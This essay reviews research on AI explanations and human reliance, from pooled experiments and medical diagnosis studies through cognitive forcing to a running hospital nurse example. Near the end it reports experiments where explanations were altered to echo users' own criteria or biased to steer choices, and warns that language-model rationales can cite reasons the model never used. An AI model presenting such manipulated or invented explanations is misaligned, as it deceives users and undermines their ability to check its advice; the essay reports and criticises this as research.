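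A complete explanation with eight weights made people rely less on the model where it was reliable, and showing the weights in either version made them rely on it more where it was badly wrong. However, the participants were lay people using one model of one housing market, and the eight-weight version included an odd-looking penalty for having more rooms, which may have made some of them trust the model less.

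### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did the same for generative AI. This time AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers.

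| | Experiments of 2020–2023 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| When the AI gave an explanation | No significant difference | Larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002) |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was better at the task, would have done better still. The analyses disagree about explanations. The first found that they made no significant difference and suggested that researchers might focus on other things. The second found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations.

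Explanations may have become more useful now that language models write them, but the two analyses don't establish this. Both compare experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, rather than the same advice with and without an explanation. The experiments may also have differed in how good the AI was or how hard the task was. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as descriptive. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

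Explanations could still have an effect despite the earlier result, because helpful and harmful effects could cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on other things, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments included two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust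 advice about it.

If they are right, an explanation should do experts more good than it does lay people, because experts can tell when it is wrong.

### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of user. In the first study, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each person judged twelve photographs with and without an AI's help, and the AI was right about ten of them.

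Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to people's accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
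| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The neglect account predicts this pattern, since on that account an explanation makes advice more persuasive without helping people check it. The overall gains did not differ significantly, but the gap between right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the written explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

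Written explanations persuaded people even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. The explanations rarely described features that were absent, but they often cited signs of cancer that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. The mole was a little irregular, so a reader who looked at the photograph would probably have agreed.

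These were not complete explanations. One model made the prediction and a separate language model then wrote reasons for it, so the reasons were not an account of what the first model had used. They were more like the short causal stories that people find satisfying than like the hospital's table.

In the second study, 153 primary care doctors tried to name the disease in each photograph, a much harder task than choosing between two answers. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Adding the explanation therefore lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 4).

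Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the doctors had so few right answers to begin with that their accuracy could hardly fall. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI would have been misled, but her score would have stayed the same.

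The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues call such people deferential. But a student who ignored the AI would also be counted as deferential if they were too inexperienced to diagnose the cases it got wrong.

The written explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 with no AI. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, although this experiment did not allow that.

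### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence that a long explanation can help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists, with nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, diagnosed 20 real patients from scans and a short written history. Some worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a plain answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

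| Advice | Average length in words | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 63 | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses | 209 | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 80% | 12.2 points |

The step-by-step reasoning beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). The list and the reasoning were about equally long, so length alone cannot explain the gap between them. The list included alternative diagnoses, which might have helped radiologists who wanted to know why the AI chose one disease over another. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors who see it stop thinking of others.

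Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step complicates this comparison because it also changed the diagnoses. The step-by-step diagnoses were right for one more of the 20 patients than the plain answers, and for three more than the top diagnoses on the lists. Each patient counts for 5 percentage points, and the radiologists followed correct step-by-step advice at least 91% of the time, so one extra correct diagnosis could have added up to 4.5 points and three could have added up to 13.6. The AI's better diagnoses could account for much of the advantage over plain answers and all of the advantage over lists.

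Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with mixed results. When they adjusted for whether the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain answer. But when they kept only patients for whom the AI was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three forms, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists who saw it were right about 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the list and 90% for the plain answer. The researchers note that this check excludes the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. In another analysis that accounted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the advantage over the plain answer was no longer significant (p = 0.081).

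They believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot the AI's mistakes. This is how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's:

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect separate results for cases in which the AI's explanation was correct and cases in which it was not. Overreliance was much lower with the reasoning than with the list, but not much lower than with the plain answer. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about equally often with the reasoning and the plain answer, but accepted more of the right ones with the reasoning. The plain answer usually included a brief justification, so the experiment doesn't show how radiologists would have done with no explanation.

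Expertise may still explain part of the contrast with the primary care doctors. A doctor who can name only one skin disease in nine from a photograph has little knowledge to check an explanation against, and for that task may be closer to a lay person than to a radiologist reading a scan. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorems about the need for such knowledge support this interpretation.

### Explanations that a reader can check

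*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks that differ in whether everything needed to check an explanation is on the page. In one, 100 students worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing picture in a grid of nine. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, each based on a short written argument. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in both tasks. The table shows how often students were right, with 20 students in each group.

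| What students saw | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| Prediction only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and AI's written explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert's written explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Prediction and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Prediction and probability of each answer | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, adding a written explanation to the prediction raised accuracy by only 3.5 points. An earlier experiment with 27 students had a similar result. They were right 37.0% of the time working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation slightly increased their confidence.

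Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, which is how often students found the right answer when the AI was wrong. On the visual puzzles, recovery was 16.2% (13 of 80 decisions) with the written explanation and 37.5% (30 of 80) with the probabilities. In the first version of the paper, they called the differences in recovery highly significant and concluded that fluent explanations hide an AI's errors. But they printed the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake.

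A revised version, now called *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives p = 0.055 for the overall difference in recovery, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It now concludes only that no single kind of support was best for both tasks. The gap is large and may well be real, but with 20 students in each group, the experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment also compares explanations with probabilities, so it isn't evidence that students would have recovered more often with the prediction alone.

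The logic questions turned out very differently. With the AI's explanation, students accepted 89% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the prediction. They also correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 27.5%. Their overall accuracy with the explanation was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. In this research, people assisted by an AI don't usually outperform it.

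A plausible reason is that explanations of logic questions are easier to check than explanations of visual puzzles. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a student can compare each step with the original argument and see whether it follows without outside knowledge. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to turn the words back into shapes. The explanation of a logic question also supplies some of the reasoning, which she can then inspect.

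A reader's check of an explanation is useful only if it comes out differently when the AI is wrong. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' study could look at the mole, but what they saw seemed to confirm the explanation.

None of these experiments, however, varied checkability alone. Cohen and colleagues point out that their two tasks also differed in the AI, the quality of its explanations and the usefulness of its probabilities. On the logic questions, the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities, so the probabilities were little help. Checkability also does not easily explain the results for the expert's explanations. Those were in words too, and students could have checked them in the same way, but they raised accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 24 for the AI's.

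### How often the AI is wrong

The effect of a persuasive explanation also depends on how often the AI is wrong, as the simple formula for accuracy showed earlier. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a fuller formula, which includes the person's own accuracy. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *q* the AI's accuracy. Let *t* be the share of right advice that the person accepts after starting with a wrong answer, and *f* the share of wrong advice that the person accepts after starting with a right one. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, then

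accuracy = *hq* + *h*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*qt*.

The first term covers cases in which the person and the advice are both correct. The second covers cases in which the person is correct and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases in which the person is wrong and accepts correct advice.

Now suppose an explanation is persuasive but uninformative, so that it raises *t* and *f* by the same amount, *d*. The third term grows by (1 − *h*)*qd* and the second shrinks by *h*(1 − *q*)*d*. The difference simplifies to

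change in accuracy = (*q* − *h*)*d*.

An explanation of this kind helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and does harm when it is less accurate. For example, a nurse might be right 70% of the time on her own, and an explanation might make her 20 percentage points more likely to accept advice she disagrees with. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the explanation raises her accuracy by 4 points, or 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7). If the AI is right 50% of the time, the same explanation lowers her accuracy by 4 points.

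Xu and colleagues' figures for lay people allow a similar calculation with real data. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If people responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, the AI's help would change their accuracy as follows.

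| AI's accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and written explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 | +3.7 |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +4.7 | +7.7 | +2.9 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

The explanation stops helping when the AI's accuracy falls to about 58%. The formula puts this point at about 70%, people's accuracy without the AI. The difference may be because the written explanations were slightly more persuasive when they were right, or because the photographs that fooled the AI were not equally hard for people. People might also become more careful if they learned that the AI was wrong half the time, and then the bottom row would be too pessimistic.

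Experiments may disagree partly because researchers chose different accuracy rates for the AI. The AI was right 83% of the time for Xu and colleagues' lay participants, 60% for Cohen and colleagues' students, and 50% in Matschak and colleagues' experiment on used cars. If an explanation mainly makes people more willing to follow advice, its measured benefit will depend on how many wrong predictions the researchers included.

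The explanations of the logic questions, by contrast, helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If students reacted the same way at other error rates, these explanations would raise accuracy by about 26 percentage points with an AI that was right 90% of the time and by about 23 with one that was right 50% of the time. To predict whether an explanation would help its nurses, a hospital would need to know how much the explanation changes their accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong, and how often its own model is wrong.

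It would also need to know which mistakes the nurses were making. A missed melanoma and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's help raised lay people's accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed harmless moles and the overall gain was about 6 points, so accuracy on the melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point.

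## Fitting explanations to the decision and to the person

The nurse planning her home visit can use two of the eight entries in the hospital's table, the number of medicines and the fact that the patient lives alone. The hospital could put these on the first screen and keep the full table behind a button (the details are invented):

| First screen | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|
| Takes nine medicines (list updated 3 July) | Compare the tablets in the house with the list |
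| Lives alone (recorded in March) | Ask who shops, cooks and visits |
| Button: show all eight factors | |

The new screen leaves out the "+4" for medicines, because the nurse might think that stopping them would lower the patient's risk by that amount. It adds dates, so she can see that the entry for living alone is several months old.

Kleinberg and Marsh's highlighted diagrams worked in a similar way, but the researchers already knew the right answers. The hospital doesn't know what is wrong in this patient's home, so it needs a general rule, such as showing whatever a nurse can check or change during a visit. Someone has to write a separate rule for each kind of decision. A pharmacist reviewing the same patient would want to see his kidney function, since weak kidneys clear some drugs slowly. The hospital also has to name the decision before it can use the measure of an explanation's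 value that Guo and colleagues propose.

The button helps only the nurses who press it. Harvard describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see an AI's prediction of who was the greater risk, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was available. If nurses behaved like this, most would never open the full table, and they would not see anything the rule had wrongly left out.

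### Answering the question the user has

A nurse choosing which of two patients to visit may wonder why the model gives one of them 50% and the other 15% (the second patient's figures are also invented). The software can explain the difference by subtracting one patient's attributions from the other's.

| Factor | This patient | Other patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous admissions | +14 | −6 | 20 |
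| Kidney function | +5 | −1 | 6 |
| Living alone | +3 | −2 | 5 |
| Number of medicines | +4 | +2 | 2 |
| Age | +6 | +5 | 1 |
| Weekend discharge | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from hospital | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Follow-up visit attended | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | +30 | −5 | 35 |

Age is the second-largest entry in the first patient's own table, but it hardly matters here because the other patient is nearly as old. The screen could show that most of the gap comes from previous admissions, with kidney function and living alone accounting for much of the rest. This takes almost no computation, but the nurse has to indicate which patients she is comparing, which she could do by selecting both.

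Experiments on contrastive explanations have had inconsistent results. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, also criticises how they are usually designed, with the machine recommending one option and explaining why the others are worse. A user who prefers another option isn't told why it might be right, and can't compare two options the machine has rejected.

### Evidence for and against the user's own options

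Miller's alternative is hypothesis-driven support, which he also calls "evaluative AI". The user chooses an option to consider, and the system lists the evidence for and against it, usually without recommending anything. In his example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the mark's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then review the evidence for and against the other two.

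Miller thinks this suits the way experts make decisions. They use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then test each one. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. So he doesn't want designers to suppress fast thinking, which he considers a large part of expertise.

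He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that considering several options is unlikely to be less work. He recommends the method for serious, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about. It would suit a difficult diagnosis better than a nurse's daily list of a hundred patients.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, carried out the first controlled comparison of this method with recommendations. Their system calculated a "weight of evidence" for each fact *x* and each possible answer *h*:

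weight = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

Suppose 40% of patients who return to hospital have missed doses of their medicine, compared with 10% of those who don't return. Missed doses are four times as common among patients who return, so their weight for "will return" is log 4, which counts in favour because it is positive. If 20% of all patients return, the odds of return are 1 to 4 before anyone knows about the missed doses. Multiplying by four makes them 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

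The system adds the weights of several facts, which is correct only if the facts are independent of each other once the answer is known. Often they aren't. For example, patients with weak kidneys also tend to take many medicines, so adding both weights could count the same illness twice.

In the experiment, 302 people judged whether twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

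| What people saw | Agreed when the model was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the model's answer, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave their answer of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. People who saw evidence about all three prices scored significantly better than both other groups and took about as long. But someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25, better than any of the groups.

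The benefit also depended on how often the model was wrong. Compared with a recommendation, evidence about every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and with right ones by 6.6. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would make fewer correct decisions overall with the evidence than with a recommendation, even if they got the right answer every time they stopped following a wrong prediction.

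Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence about all three prices used the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices were equally plausible. But for one house, all the evidence about a medium price was favourable, and strong evidence counted against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high, so evidence can still mislead people when the recommendation is removed.

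Kornowicz (2024) got less encouraging results in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, and paid them more for better estimates. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the model's estimate. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the method did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

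Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened the evidence in every round. When they described their decisions afterwards, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the facts about each person, compared with 3.1 for people with no AI. Kornowicz suggests that people relied on the system for some of their thinking, even though it made no recommendation.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) argues that accuracy alone can hide how a system changes people's decisions. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among people given a recommendation, people who could explore evidence without a recommendation, and people with no AI.

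The researchers also separated how well people could tell the two cases apart from how much evidence they wanted before saying that the theme was present. The second quantity, called the criterion, is

*c* = −½ [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)].

The hit rate is how often people say the theme is present when it is, and the false alarm rate is how often they say so when it isn't. *Z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A lower *c* means people say "present" on weaker evidence.

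Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation didn't change it significantly, but people who did this took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. Benk and Miller regard the lower criterion as a hidden bias that could lead a forensic analyst, for example, to accuse more innocent people. In this task, though, people working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower criterion wasn't necessarily worse.

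Of these three experiments, only Le and colleagues' found better judgements, and it used a model that was wrong half the time. All three tested lay people, although Miller designed the method for experts.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they accept it. The idea came from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and pauses to make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions for AI advice. People had to click a button to see the advice, make their own decision before seeing the advice and then choose whether to revise it, or wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

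The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often people were right.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
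| Ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Full decision, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Full decision, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% in choosing the ingredient. For the full decision, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all meals, they were no more accurate than with ordinary explained advice. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

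People rated the systems with forcing as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked these systems slightly less on average, but the differences were not significant. However, the more people trusted or liked the system they used, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, it raised the share of correct full decisions on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups clearly improved at choosing the ingredient, by similar amounts (21 and 17 points), so the inequality appeared mainly in the harder, two-part decision.

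Forcing has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in a study with 373 participants, three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, presumably the people designers most want to reach.

Miller objects that forcing only delays the machine's opinion, and that the explanation still covers only the recommended option when it appears. One way to remove the opinion altogether is to show the explanation without the recommendation. Kornowicz mentions an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which this improved decisions and learning. In Le and colleagues' experiment, it produced the highest underreliance of the three designs, at 41.3%, because people struggled to work out which price the evidence supported.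 Le and colleagues suggest that the connection between explanation and answer was easier to see in Gajos and Mamykina's task.

For the nurse, a light form of forcing might be enough. Before the screen opens, the system could prompt her to say what she expects to find at the patient's home. She might then remember that his daughter moved in last week, before an out-of-date entry distracts her. Doing this for every patient would soon become tiresome, so the hospital might save it for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

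### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify that the machine's answer is correct. Describing how the machine reached the answer is not enough. For example, a person can check a completed sudoku in a minute without knowing how a computer filled in the grid, even though solving it themselves might take half an hour.

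*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, that fit this argument. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also describes an experiment in which seeing part of an AI's solution helped people avoid wrong answers more than seeing no explanation, but seeing the complete solution helped more still. Leaving steps out of a solution can make it harder to check, because readers can't check a step they don't see.

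Fok and Weld acknowledge that most decisions can't be checked the way a sudoku solution can. The nurse can check only the model's inputs, because nothing she can look at today will prove whether a patient will be back in hospital next month. If the patient's daughter now lives with him, the model's estimate used a false record, but an estimate based on a correct record could still be wrong.

Explanations can also draw people's attention away from what they are meant to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's suggestions for a shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, people spent more time looking at the explanation and less time looking at the plan. The paper suggests that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. People liked the explanations, but did not become significantly more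 confident or more likely to accept the advice.

This is a reason to make the hospital's first screen short and have it direct the nurse to check something outside the screen. For example, it could show "Compare the tablets in the house with the list" instead of "Number of medicines: +4", which doesn't tell her what to check.

### Typical cases for fast thinking

Other designers want explanations that people can use with little effort. One such explanation is a prototype, a typical example of a category. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that prototypes suit fast thinking, because people naturally classify things by comparing them with a typical case, while a table of attributions requires them to weigh many numbers.

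A prototype can be a whole case, such as the record of one typical patient who returned. Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer parts of cases, which combine a few facts into a recognisable idea. For example, a house of at least 250 square metres, built since 2020 and within two kilometres of the city centre, is a "luxury property". The hospital's screen might show "frail and without help at home" instead of listing age, medicines and living alone.

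They expect a prototype that doesn't fit the case to surprise people and make them think slowly. They compare this to cognitive forcing, but the interruption would come only when something looked wrong.

The paper reviews earlier research and does not test this idea. It cites a study in which people preferred examples to attributions and understood them better, but says the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in stressful practical settings. Few methods exist for finding useful parts in tables of data, and showing a real patient's record as a typical case could breach that patient's privacy.

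Similar cases, which resemble prototypes, have had mixed results in experiments. In the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, people kept more of their own correct answers with similar cases than with attributions, partly because the cases included the true outcomes. In Xu and colleagues' study, similar photographs did slightly more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong. A quick comparison can also miss the difference that matters. The hospital's patient looks like a typical frail man without help at home, and only someone who knows about his daughter would see that he isn't one.

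### Selecting can also be steering

Whoever chooses what an explanation leaves out can influence the decision. Suppose a patient's estimated risk equals the 20% baseline because some factors add 15 points and others subtract 15. A screen that showed only the factors raising his risk would make him look at high risk, and one that showed only the factors lowering it would make him look safe, even though every number on both screens would be correct.

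Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested a less honest kind of adjustment, which changes the numbers themselves. They first worked out from each person's unaided decisions how much weight that person gave to different facts. Then they mixed these weights with the AI's:

weight shown = α × person's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight.

When α is 0, the explanation describes the AI, and when α is 1, it repeats the user's own criteria. Suppose the hospital's model gives previous admissions 14 and living alone 3, while a nurse would give them 4 and 8. If α is 0.75, the screen shows 6.5 for previous admissions and 6.75 for living alone. The prediction is still 50%, but the nurse sees her main concern at the top of the list, even though the model hardly used it.

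The experiment had 167 participants and three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. Each person made 50 decisions with the AI's help, ten at each of five values of α. The AI's predictions were the same whatever the explanation, and participants did not learn about the adjustment until afterwards.

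Yang and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI significantly more often in the income and dating tasks when α was 0.75 or higher. In the dating task, even 0.25 was enough. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but people became more satisfied with the AI and trusted it more. A false explanation therefore either changed people's decisions or improved their opinion of the AI without helping them decide.

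When participants learned what had happened, 71.8% objected to such adjustments in high-stakes decisions like the one about reoffending. For such decisions, 95.2% thought designers should disclose the adjustment, and 64.7% thought disclosure should be compulsory. They were more willing to accept adjustments in the dating task but still expected to be told.

This result is a reason to be careful with personalised explanations, because people most easily accept explanations that agree with them. It does not show that choosing among true entries has the same effect, but a system that always put the nurse's favourite factor first could create a similar impression without changing any numbers.

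*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that when AIs recommended the option people had not favoured, people more often sought advice from those that gave reasons they shared. Sharing people's reasons made no detectable difference when the AIs recommended the favoured option. Perhaps people wanted to hear the other side from someone with similar values. If so, an explanation based on reasons the user shares could help them consider an alternative, provided those reasons were true.

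*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) examines a system that automatically biases its explanations to steer people toward better decisions. It helped users who followed its hints, but led some users who distrusted the AI to choose the opposite of what it suggested. Such a system also needs a way to identify the better decision, and if it had one, it could simply recommend that decision.

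The hospital can reduce the danger by setting its rule before the model makes a prediction. A rule to show whatever a nurse can check or change during a visit does not depend on whether the patient's estimate is high or low. For deciding whether to visit at all, the rule should include the strongest factors on both sides. Keeping the full table behind the button lets a suspicious nurse or an inspector see what the rule left out.

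### Who needs the complete explanation

A targeted explanation doesn't suit someone looking for faults in the model. In the hospital's table, living further away lowers a patient's estimate by a point. The nurse can ignore this, but a developer should want to know why. Perhaps patients who live far away go to a different hospital when they fall ill again, so this hospital's records show them as having stayed well. If so, the model has learned from faulty data, and a short list would leave out the clue because distance is one of the two smallest entries in the table.

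Karolczak and Stefanowski also defend attributions for this purpose, which can show, for example, that a model bases its predictions on spreadsheet row numbers. An auditor checking for discrimination similarly needs every factor, because a harmless-looking one, such as a postcode, may stand in for race. Nobody can select the relevant factors for the auditor in advance, because finding them is the auditor's job.

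A simplified explanation can also misrepresent the model. Medicines and living alone together account for 7 of the 33 points that raise the patient's estimate. A nurse who saw only these two factors might think that sorting out his medicines and finding him company would remove most of his predicted risk. The screen should at least show that other factors contributed more. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn of a worse problem when a language model turns a prediction into a readable story, because the story can include plausible reasons that the predictive model never used.

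Whether a summary counts as accurate depends on its purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants, using a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing which reasons to give. It argues that judging whether the reasons are faithful to the model involves deciding what they should explain, what the rules require the lender to disclose and what the disclosure is for. An applicant who wants to correct a mistake in her file may need different reasons from one who wants to qualify next year.

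People contesting a decision need to know about anything that might be wrong with it, including details that an explanation targeted at staff would omit. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

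Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for this kind of high-risk system to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so it is less clear when people will be able to rely on it.

The phrase "main elements" allows an organisation to choose what to explain, but the choice has to suit the person affected by the decision. Suppose the hospital offers home visits only to patients with estimates above 40% and turns down a man whose estimate is 38% because its records are missing two of his earlier admissions. The nurse's short screen covers his tablets and living arrangements, but to challenge the refusal he would need to know the cut-off and how many admissions the model had counted.
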